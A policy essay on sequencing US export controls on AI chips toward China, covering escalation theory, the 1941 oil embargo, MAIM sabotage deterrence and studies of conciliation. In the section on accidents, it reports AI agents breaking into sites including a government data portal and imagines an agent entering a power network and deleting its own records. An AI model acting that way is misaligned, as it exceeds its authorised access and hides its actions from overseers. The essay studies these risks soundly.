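Before it imposes a restriction, a government can find out how long it could do without whatever the rival might withhold. The Pentagon's ban on Chinese magnets dates from a 2018 law, yet defence companies are asking Congress to delay it again, according to *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearDefense. The article correctly argues that stockpiles alone give mining companies no lasting reason to expand, but they would have given Washington the time it lacked in 2025. If car and weapons makers had held a year's supply of magnets, China's controls would have taken a year, not a few weeks, to hurt them, and American negotiators could have waited.

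Since nobody can stockpile rented computing, Washington would have lost little by telling Beijing in September that a rule was coming and on what conditions it would soften it. In public, it gave three days' notice and stated no conditions. The 90-day period for existing data centres partly makes up for this, because the two governments can still discuss how BIS will handle applications.

A truce should define the measures it forbids. Washington presents the November rule as closing a loophole in existing controls, while Beijing calls it a new restriction. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thought the fallout could depend on whether Beijing accepted the American description. Two sentences in the Busan agreement might have settled the matter, for instance by preserving the United States' right to stop evasion of its 2022 controls and committing it not to lower the performance limits.

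Narrow scope also helps limit retaliation. The November rule left recommendation systems alone, which spared a large commercial use that has little to do with frontier AI and gave some of China's biggest technology companies less reason to demand retaliation. But the rule's reach into other countries gave China more reason to retaliate. Both Chinese ministries complained that Washington was interfering in China's trade with third countries, and some of those countries have grievances of their own. The rule threatens import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight points out that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the new authorisations and will face immediate disruption unless they already have another. If Washington had first agreed the licensing terms with Singapore and Malaysia, both governments would have had more reason to enforce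 them, and Beijing would have found it harder to present the rule as bullying. Malaysia was already moving that way, since its trade minister had said days earlier that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports.

The rival also needs a way to hold back without looking weak. China's threat applied only "if the US persists", so Beijing can decide later whether the US has done so. China has suspended its minerals ban only until a set date, first for about a year and then for two months, so it can show restraint by extending the suspension or retaliate by letting it lapse. The American exemption for the $30 billion of goods gave China's commerce ministry something to welcome on the day it condemned the tariffs. But short suspensions expire often, and each expiry could bring a crisis. Five deadlines now fall between 10 January and 17 February.

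Washington has done worst at spacing its measures out. In the two weeks after the November rule, different departments added a blacklist entry for Megaspeed, a tariff proposal and a warning to investors. Each had its own history, but Beijing judges them together. On 1 December its commerce ministry listed the rule on rented computing alongside more than 20 telecoms measures since Busan, sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and planned limits on investment (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). A single office that had to approve the date of every measure against China could at least keep a minor one from setting off the retaliation that a major one had avoided.

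## Keeping economic pressure from leading to sabotage or war

China has so far answered American restrictions mostly with restrictions of its own. A plan to widen the American lead for another year or two assumes that China will keep doing so, but that could change in three ways. Each government could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack and respond in kind until a crisis breaks out. China could resort to sabotage or force early because it expects to be weaker later. Officials who already fear an attack could also mistake an accident for one.

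### When firmness deters and when it provokes

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways to understand a rival that is arming. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and doubts its opponent's resolve, so concessions encourage it and firmness stops it. The usual example is Hitler in 1938. In the spiral model, the rival is arming because it is afraid, so firmness confirms its fears and it arms faster. The usual example is Europe before 1914. A rival may build the same weapons in either case.

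A spiral can start even when neither side wants to attack, because much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look the same. It nearly disappears when defending is easier and others can see that a state is only defending itself.

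Preparing to attack with AI looks much like preparing to defend with it. The same chips can run a hospital's software or plan a cyberattack, and a satellite photograph doesn't show which they are doing. Experts still disagree about whether AI will make attacking easier. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find an enemy's missile submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat the search.

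Outsiders can also read export controls as either a security measure or an attempt to hold a rival back. The Commerce Department justified the October 2022 rules by pointing to military uses. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Sullivan may have meant only to be prudent, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that the aim was to hold China back.

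Different models may fit China on different issues. Beijing openly wants control of Taiwan, so the deterrence model seems right for that issue. On chips, it seems mainly to fear depending on the United States, which fits the spiral model better. Washington can be firm about an invasion while being reassuring about civilian technology, provided Chinese officials can tell which measures serve which purpose.

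### Why a weakening rival might act early

States can also go to war without misunderstanding each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why two states would ever fight when both know that war is destructive. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would lose 10 by fighting, win or lose. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 to war.

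Fearon gave three reasons why rival states might fight instead of making a deal. They may misjudge each other's strength, since each has a reason to bluff. They may be unable to divide what they are disputing, though he thought this less important. Or they may have a commitment problem, meaning that if they made a deal, one of them would later have the power and the motive to break it.

A commitment problem is most dangerous when power is shifting. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but both sides know it will then be able to demand more. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the condition for this to cause war. The declining state fights if it expects more from fighting now than from the rising state's best credible offer, which is everything the rising state could hand over today plus the least it would have to leave the declining state later. A large,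 fast shift in power can meet this condition, but during a slow one the rising state can make up the difference with concessions along the way.

In the earlier hypothetical bargain over AI, a deal today gives the rival 45 out of 100. If the leader tightens its controls for a year instead, the rival has an 80 per cent chance of a deal worth 30, so waiting is worth 24 to it. The rival would then prefer any hostile option it values above 24 to waiting. Suppose it can sabotage the leader's data centres, and gets 45 if this works and 10 if it fails.

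| What the rival gets without sabotage | Value | Chance of success above which it prefers sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A year of tighter controls, then perhaps a deal | 24 | 40% |
| A deal today, under threat of tighter controls | 34 | 69% |
| A deal today, without that threat | 45 | None, since even success would gain it nothing |

The leader also has to account for the risk of sabotage. Waiting was worth 56 to it and a deal today was worth 55, so two more percentage points of risk would make waiting the worse choice.

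The rival also has to believe that the leader will keep the deal. Suppose the deal is worth 100 in total, but only 10 of that arrives in the first year, and afterwards the leader is strong enough to leave the rival only 10 per cent of the rest. Even if the leader gave the rival all of the first year's value, the rival would get only 10 plus 9, or 19. It would prefer sabotage with a 30 per cent chance of success, which is worth 20.5. AI that rapidly improves itself could shift power this fast.

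Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China would start a war over AI. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and officials will find superintelligence harder to dismiss as AI does more of the research on its successors.

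### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to be weaker later. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied itself with Germany and Italy in September 1940. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), the United States restricted exports to Japan in stages. It stopped selling Japan aviation fuel and some scrap metal in July 1940, all scrap iron that September, and then iron ore, steel and copper. But it still sold Japan oil. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States.

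On 2 July 1941 Japanese leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could attack British Malaya and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies. They already feared harsher American sanctions. On 26 July, Roosevelt's *Statement on the Executive Order on Freezing Japanese and Chinese Assets* (1941) announced US government control over all trade involving Japanese interests.

President Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing to Japan because he thought a complete cutoff would drive it to seize the Dutch oil fields. He described the licences as a "noose around Japan's neck" that he could jerk now and then. Japanese buyers needed both an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their frozen money. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, and Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, who had both long wanted harsher sanctions, used these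 procedures to refuse every request. By 1 August American oil exports to Japan had stopped, according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview*. When Roosevelt found out later that month, he let the cutoff stand. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost half to three-quarters of its foreign trade.

Japan had about 54 million barrels of oil in storage, according to CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs. It was using more than 32 million a year and producing about 3 million. At that rate its stocks would last 22 months, or less if it launched a major campaign. The head of Japan's planning board warned on 6 September 1941 that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. Japan's planners also expected its navy to shrink relative to America's, from 70 per cent of its tonnage in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and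 30 per cent in 1944.

Talks continued in Washington, where Japan's ambassador, Admiral Nomura, met Secretary of State Hull during much of the year. A second envoy joined him on 15 November (WW2 Days' *U.S. Moral Embargo on Exports to Japan*). The Americans wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from Indochina and China. Japan offered to advance no further in Southeast Asia if the United States restored trade, supplied oil and stopped interfering in China. Nomura also proposed a return to the situation before July: Japan would leave southern Indochina, and the United States would sell it oil again. The heads of the US Army and Navy liked the idea because it would give them more time to prepare, but the US government didn't pursue it.

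On 1 November, Japanese leaders agreed to act in early December unless diplomacy succeeded by 30 November. Friar Musings' *From Dialogue to War* recounts that Emperor Hirohito gave his final approval on 1 December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

Acheson had thought that no rational Japanese leader would attack a country so much stronger. Several Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but the alternatives they saw were giving up their empire or running out of fuel. They hoped to inflict enough losses that the Americans would settle. American deterrence also backfired. Roosevelt had kept the fleet in Hawaii as a warning, but Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's fleet, observed that this also put the American ships within Japan's reach.

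Record blames the war only partly on the embargo. Japan's conquests were the root cause, and Record thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Japanese leaders had accepted the risk of war with the United States when they decided to move south, before the embargo began. The embargo then gave them a deadline. Roosevelt never clearly warned Japan that attacking British or Dutch colonies would mean war with the United States, so the case is a poor test of whether a clear threat would have worked.

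### Trade expectations, and how chips differ from oil

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that a state that depends on trade has a strong reason to stay at peace if it expects the trade to continue, but may fight to secure what it needs if it expects its partners to cut it off. Snyder (2015) reviews the argument in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*. The podcast *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* contrasts Japan in 1941 with China since 1990, which has wanted peace because trade was making it richer.

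If Copeland is right, the danger of a restriction depends heavily on what the rival thinks will come next. A harsh restriction with a stated end may be safer than a mild one that looks like the first of many. The steady tightening of restrictions in 1940 and early 1941 fits this, since it made Japanese leaders expect an oil embargo before there was one.

In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that work explaining war by states' expectations doesn't explain where those expectations come from, which makes the theory hard to test. The theory is also hard to use, because Washington can't easily find out what Beijing expects. Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) count Britain's attack on China in 1856 as another war over economic dependence, but accept that such wars may be rare.

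Chips also differ from oil in ways that make war less likely. A navy stops when its fuel runs out, but a data centre can run the same chips for years. A chip ban therefore makes China fall behind without setting a date by which it must act. China makes some chips itself and can retaliate by withholding rare earths. Japan could hope to capture oil wells, but an army that captured a chip factory would still need foreign suppliers to run it. Above all, a war between China and the United States could become nuclear.

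The comparison holds better for relative power. If Beijing comes to believe that AI will decide which country is militarily stronger, a shrinking share of compute could worry it as much as the naval figures worried Tokyo. Officials can still make a restriction harsher than the president intended. Those at the Bureau of Industry and Security could turn case-by-case review into a ban by refusing every application. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today* draws a similar parallel with the disputes inside the American government over how to apply sanctions.

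Rented computing is the closest equivalent to the oil that the United States stopped selling to Japan in 1941, since nobody can stockpile it and the February licensing deadline could cut off much of it at once. Japan knew the American terms, though it found them unacceptable, whereas the United States has never told China what would end the main chip controls.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

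A rival that can't catch up may still be able to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to do this and think it could prevent a race. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state comes close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals disable the project, and since every state expects this, none should try to build one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold services to AI developers and the US military.

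Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), attacks on a rival's AI project would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres, and could finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs develop their own successors without human researchers. To keep the arrangement stable, states would explain in advance what they would do, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on threatening to punish an attack.

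Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't see enough of each other's AI progress for threats of sabotage to be a reliable deterrent. They can count chips, but better algorithms also drive progress, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Washington might sabotage a harmless Chinese project, such as stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, or fail to notice a powerful new method. Each side would also know that the other might attack on weak evidence, which would give it a reason to attack first.

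Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt frontier AI development, had already called this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it could detect only through those inspections.

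The threshold is also unclear, because AI is taking over AI research gradually and no particular day marks the start of a recursion. MIRI adds that a recursion might leave too little time to respond, and would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also think a vague line can deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has tested the limit. A vague line works for attacks that everyone would recognise, but a company could automate its research without even its own government noticing.

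Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project without starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would be taking an enormous risk. Smaller attacks might only cause delays, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the exercises MIRI describes, the two sides often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if better security makes covert sabotage impossible, deterrence will depend on missiles alone.

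Another weakness, according to Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state has little reason to stop its AI project, because it would lose about as much by stopping as it would if a rival destroyed the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and that small attacks would warn it before larger ones. But these effects would only slow the race, and the original aim was to prevent it.

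Even if MAIM wouldn't keep the peace, its premise is a problem for a strategy of applying pressure first. A rival that expects to be dominated has a motive for sabotage, and that motive grows with the leader's advantage. Copying has so far given China a less dangerous way to keep up. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing weights as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap. American companies have good reasons to protect their weights, but doing so would close off a nondestructive way to restore the balance.

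Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Backup power for hospitals and ordinary cloud services should not alarm anyone, but a government that moved its most powerful AI project underground could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

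### Taiwan's chip factories

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, as its territory. Invading Taiwan would probably not solve China's chip shortage, because TSMC's foreign suppliers would stop serving its factories. But export controls change what each side would lose if a war stopped those factories.

When Chinese companies could freely buy TSMC's best chips, both countries had a similar stake in keeping its factories running. China now has less to lose. A war would cut off most of Nvidia's chip supply, which is much larger than Huawei's, while SMIC could keep making chips for Huawei until its parts or memory ran out. The United States would keep the chips it already had, so its lead in total compute would mostly stop growing rather than vanish. A Chinese leader who thought the gap was about to become decisive might still see great value in stopping its growth.

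Chips are far from Beijing's only reason to threaten Taiwan. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) describes how China sharply increased its military threats after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls. A war would also endanger China's trade in almost everything besides chips. Rendall and colleagues argue more narrowly that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

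Washington can reduce this danger by not announcing major chip restrictions during Chinese military exercises or alongside arms sales to Taiwan. Building more chip factories in the United States would limit the damage from a war, but it could lead Beijing to doubt that Washington would still defend Taiwan.

### An accident that looks like an attack

OpenAI's AI agents broke into multiple sites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it wasn't attacking.

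Officials interpret such an incident partly by what they already expect. Suppose, as an invented example, that an American AI agent gets into a Chinese power company's network and deletes the records of what it did, and that such deletion is three times as likely in a deliberate attack as in an accident. In a calm period, Chinese officials might start with a 5 per cent estimate that an intrusion is deliberate, and the deletion would raise this to about 14 per cent. In a tense period, they might start at 25 per cent, and the same evidence would raise their estimate to 50 per cent. If the Americans then shared technical records that were five times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the 50 per cent estimate would fall to about 17 per cent.

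The records would help only if Chinese officials believed them. If the two countries were already sabotaging each other in secret, as MAIM allows, both would have used accidents as cover stories, so a true explanation would be harder to believe.

The September summit promised a channel for AI incidents but produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer a call.

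### How the orders compare

| Order | Fear of attack | Rival acts early | Accident misread | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure first | Rises with each new restriction | Most likely, since the gap grows and the leader offers nothing | More likely, unless contact continues | The leader may provoke the attack it fears |
| Talks first | Lower, if the leader's terms are clear | Less likely before the deadline, more likely if talks fail | Less likely | The rival buys more chips while they talk |
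| Both at once, linked | Depends on whether the leader keeps its side | Less likely, since the rival would lose the benefits of the deal | Less likely, but a trade dispute could cut off contact | The leader gives up some of its restrictions |
| Both at once, kept apart | Somewhat lower | Little change | Least likely, if the line stays open during disputes | Officials' time, and little else |

Applying pressure first looks better if China is driven mainly by ambition. In that case, restrictions leave it with less compute for cyberattacks or weapons, while concessions could make it bolder. Applying pressure first would also be safer if China fell behind so far and so quickly that it had no time to prepare a response. For that to happen, the United States would have to hide its progress or move very fast, but hiding progress would conflict with McGuire's version of the plan, which depends on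 Beijing seeing the gap grow.

Keeping an emergency line separate from the chip dispute makes sense whichever model fits China, but it wouldn't stop China from acting early. China will hold off only if it expects to do better by waiting than by sabotage, so at some point the United States has to make it an offer.

### Warning signs and safeguards

The most serious warning would be Chinese leaders saying that their chance to act is running out or setting a deadline, as Japanese leaders did in 1941. Washington was reading Japan's diplomatic messages that year but was still surprised by the attack on Pearl Harbor, so it can't count on recognising the signs in time. It should also watch what Chinese hackers target. Stealing model weights suggests China wants to catch up, while breaking into the power and cooling systems of data centres suggests it may be preparing sabotage. In February 2024 American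 agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. Other signs would be China moving its best chips to heavily protected secret sites, or its officials no longer answering calls during disputes.

These signs are reasons to call Beijing and delay the next restriction. None of them proves that an attack is coming, and treating them as proof could start an escalation.

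Washington should put some safeguards in place before it tightens the controls again. Both governments should test the emergency line, and American officials should have to use it before they retaliate for an intrusion that may be an accident. Hospitals and power companies need backups. The president should receive a monthly count of licences granted and refused, so that officials can't turn a limited restriction into an embargo without the president knowing.

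Washington should also have a temporary deal ready, like the one Nomura proposed in 1941. It could offer to suspend its latest restriction for 90 days if China suspended its latest countermeasure, while keeping the older chip controls in place. Such an offer would settle little, but it would give Chinese leaders a reason to put off any deadline they had set.

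## Moving from pressure to conciliation

A government that has tightened restrictions for two years and now wants to relax one has to convince its rival that it is sincere. Chinese officials could take an American offer of more chips as a sign that lost sales were hurting the United States, and hold out for further concessions. They could also suspect a trap to make Chinese companies rely on American chips again just before the next cutoff. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues found that people devalue a proposal merely because an adversary made it, which they called reactive devaluation.

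Moving from pressure to conciliation is also hard at home. Officials who backed pressure want to continue it if it seems to be working and increase it if it doesn't. When psychologists asked people to play the defence minister of one of two invented countries, the players tended to think coercion would work better on the other country and conciliation better on their own. Americans may likewise expect threats to work on Beijing, even if they would resent threats from Beijing themselves.

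The case for applying pressure before negotiating assumes that the leading state will eventually offer fair terms and keep to them. But once it has the lead it wanted, it needs a deal less, and its rival has more reason to fear that the leading state will break one.

### Hostile first and friendly first in the laboratory

Psychologists studied the change from hostility to cooperation in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that AI companies face when deciding whether to slow down. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player therefore scores more by competing, whatever the other does. In most of these experiments, people played many rounds against a simulated partner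 that followed the experimenter's instructions.

Harford and Solomon (1967), in *"Reformed sinner" and "lapsed saint" strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, compared a partner that was hostile and then cooperative (the reformed sinner) with one that did the reverse (the lapsed saint). The reformed sinner won more cooperation. This is the laboratory result that best supports being firm first. A player who has lost points to a reformed sinner knows that it can compete and has chosen to stop, whereas a lapsed saint seems to have betrayed the player. But a government has other choices, such as responding from the start to what its rival does.

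The sinner's behavior after reforming also matters. Morton Deutsch and his colleagues at Columbia University tested three kinds of partner: one that answered attacks with kindness, one that protected itself without hitting back, and one that retaliated. The partner that protected itself did best. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports a second run with an automated game, so that the experimenters' expectations couldn't influence the players. The results were much the same, except that a reformed sinner that answered attacks with kindness won less cooperation than in the first run.

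Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, recruited 192 people from a teachers' college and an actors' union. The simulated partner always cooperated, always competed, or cooperated once and then copied the player's last move. Players cooperated most with the copying partner and least with the one that always competed. They mostly exploited the partner that always cooperated, except in one version of the game that encouraged them to start by cooperating. Each person played 30 rounds with every kind of partner and was told each time that the partner was new. Experience with one partner still affected how players treated the next, so the experimenters used only the first 30 rounds, which left just six cases for each combination of game and partner.

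Another experiment more closely tested the change from pressure to conciliation. After a first exchange of penalties, a simulated opponent began sending honest promises to cooperate. At first, players whose penalties had met equal retaliation cooperated more than those who had met a fixed retaliation of 5 or 20 points. This difference faded, probably because the opponent never responded when players exploited its promises. Promises from an opponent that had not retaliated at all were not significantly less effective. Firmness therefore helped a little if it was proportionate and continued after the offer, but players didn't need a hostile opening to believe a promise.

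### Announcing a change of course

Players can mistake restraint for a trick. *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (O'Grady, 1970) describes a 1965 experiment by Shure, Meeker and Hansford in which two players had to send messages through a channel that only one could use at a time. One player was a simulated pacifist who always let the other go first and never retaliated. When the pacifist explained its intentions, some people stopped dominating the channel. Those who continued thought the pacifist was trying to embarrass and deceive them.

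O'Grady ran a similar test with 120 people. They cooperated more when their partner's moves depended on their own, and the difference grew as the partner followed its strategy more consistently. Passing notes increased cooperation in every condition. A government therefore makes its offer harder to understand if one department relaxes a rule while another adds one.

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested conciliation in a game closer to an arms race. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), students could turn missiles into factories, and a simulated partner either matched their disarmament or went slightly further. Students cooperated more with both versions of the simulated partner than with each other. Honest announcements increased cooperation with the partner that went further.

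Svenn Lindskold's 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin* found support for most parts of this approach: stating a general intention, announcing each step, carrying it out and responding to exploitation. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested the approach on 32 groups and 32 individuals over 30 rounds. It compared the approach with other strategies, including announcing moves deceitfully and silently copying the player's moves. The announced, conciliatory strategy did best with both groups and individuals.

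The wording of an offer also mattered. In a later experiment, some players received a note after ten rounds that amounted to "if you cooperate, I will", a conditional offer that leaves each side waiting for the other to move. Others received a note saying that their partner would cooperate because that was how both could earn the most. Both notes increased cooperation, but the second increased it more.

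Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between countries. Both pointed to a strategy of generally reciprocating, but offering unilateral cooperation when the two sides are stuck in mutual competition. The historical studies have difficulties too, because governments choose their strategies partly by guessing how the rival will respond, but they don't depend on how students behave.

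The games alone are weak evidence about governments. Most of Keiffer and Deutsch's players earned about $2.50, and none had to explain a concession to a legislature. Keiffer and Deutsch found that groups of three were slightly more competitive than individuals, though the difference could have been chance. Santa Barbara (1972) warns against applying findings from games directly to real conflicts, because nobody can be sure that a real conflict has the same structure as the game. The biggest difference for AI is that most of these games start afresh each round, so losing points in one round doesn't weaken a player in the next. A state that falls behind in AI may lose the ability to respond at all.

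### Osgood's plan and tit for tat

The strategy Lindskold tested came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction", he told a student group, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He hoped that conciliatory moves would be reciprocated too, and thought this could reverse the arms race. He called his plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

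Under GRIT, a government first announces that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces a small step and its date, invites the rival to respond however it likes, and takes the step on time whether or not the rival responds. It continues with different kinds of steps for a while and takes larger ones if the rival responds. Throughout, it keeps enough military strength to punish an attack. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* notes that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. *Unilateral Initiatives* adds that a step counts as genuine only if the government demands nothing in return.

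Tit for tat is simpler. As Axelrod (2000) defines it, a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other's previous move. It works well when the two sides begin on good terms and expect to keep dealing with each other. But if both are already competing, copying keeps them competing forever. A government that began with pressure is in this position. One misunderstanding can also set off a long run of alternating retaliation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund therefore proposed a more generous version in 1992, in which a player sometimes forgives a hostile move. With the payoffs given earlier, a player can forgive about one hostile move in three without making exploitation worthwhile.

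With the same payoffs, an attempt to end mutual competition is easier to justify when more rounds remain. Suppose both sides are competing, ten rounds remain, and the leader decides to cooperate for two rounds whatever the rival does. The leader gets 0 points in each of those rounds instead of 1, losing 2 points in total. If the rival then cooperates too, the leader gets 3 points a round instead of 1 for the last eight rounds, a gain of 16. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in eight. If only four rounds remain, the possible gain is 4 and the chance has to be better than one in two. A government that delays its first conciliatory step until AI is about to become dangerous similarly leaves itself little time to benefit if the step works.

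Strict reciprocity can hide a rival's motives, because if the leading state always rewards cooperation and punishes hostility, even a hostile rival has good reason to cooperate. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* finds that a state may therefore have to choose between getting cooperation now and learning what the rival really wants. The rival's motives matter much more for a deal that would leave one side exposed later than for a hotline for reporting AI accidents, where cooperation is enough.

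### How much a reassuring step should cost

The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked when a step can prove good intentions. He distinguished trustworthy states, which want to cooperate if the other side does, from untrustworthy ones, which would take advantage of the other's cooperation. A step is reassuring if it gives up more than an untrustworthy state would, but little enough that a trustworthy state can take it despite the risk of betrayal.

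Suppose a leader is considering a concession that has a 50 per cent chance of leading the rival to lower its guard. A trustworthy leader would value the resulting cooperation at 20, while a hostile one would value the chance to take advantage at 12. On average, the concession brings the trustworthy leader 10 and the hostile one 6. If making it means giving up something they both value at 8, only the trustworthy leader would do so.

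| Situation | Most a hostile leader would pay | Most a trustworthy leader would pay | Cost of a step that proves good intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a response | 6 | 10 | Between 6 and 10 |
| 25% chance of a response | 3 | 5 | Between 3 and 5 |
| 50% chance, and exploiting the rival is worth 30 | 15 | 10 | No such step |

When the two sides trust each other less, a smaller concession can be convincing, because a hostile leader has less hope that it will lull the rival. The last row is more worrying for AI. If a brief advantage could become permanent, a hostile leader would make a very large concession to get the rival to relax, so the rival would have no reason to trust any concession small enough for a trustworthy leader to make. Reassurance therefore works better before either side thinks the race is about to be decided.

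In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on people in laboratory experiments. They report strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts, though their test has the same limits as the older games.

Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe is a good example of a substantial concession. A government planning to invade Western Europe would hardly have given up those tanks. But the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons, so the cuts didn't leave it open to attack.

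Kydd's model conflicts with part of Osgood's plan. A small, reversible step is safe because the state taking it gives up little, but a hostile state could take such a step for the same reason. If Washington let Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, that would add less than half a per cent to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated China had in April. China could gain little by cheating, but it would also learn little about American intentions. A long series of such steps could eventually add up to more than a hostile state would be willing to give up. The rival's trust should then grow gradually, since a hostile leader could make the first few concessions and stop.

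### The missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal, but he also offered concessions. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles.

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and Moscow stopped jamming a recording of it on American radio, according to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014). The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to an American-backed initiative at the United Nations. The two countries agreed on a hotline on 20 June and,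 with Britain, signed a treaty on 5 August banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

The sequence looks much like Osgood's plan, and the Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But the United States had finished its atmospheric tests the previous November, so it gave up little at the time by halting them. In the same speech Kennedy announced that the three governments had already agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow. The speech probably helped, but the process had already started, and both leaders had just been frightened by how close they had come to nuclear war.

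McGuire thinks nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance before that fright, and adds that China has never had a comparable one. But the earlier record is better than he suggests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their tests and offered to stop when talks opened in Geneva at the end of October. After two more Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested again for almost three years.

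In December 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed its members to inspect each other's stations. The Soviet Union had rejected intrusive inspection at home since the Baruch Plan of 1946, but accepted it on a continent where it had few secrets.

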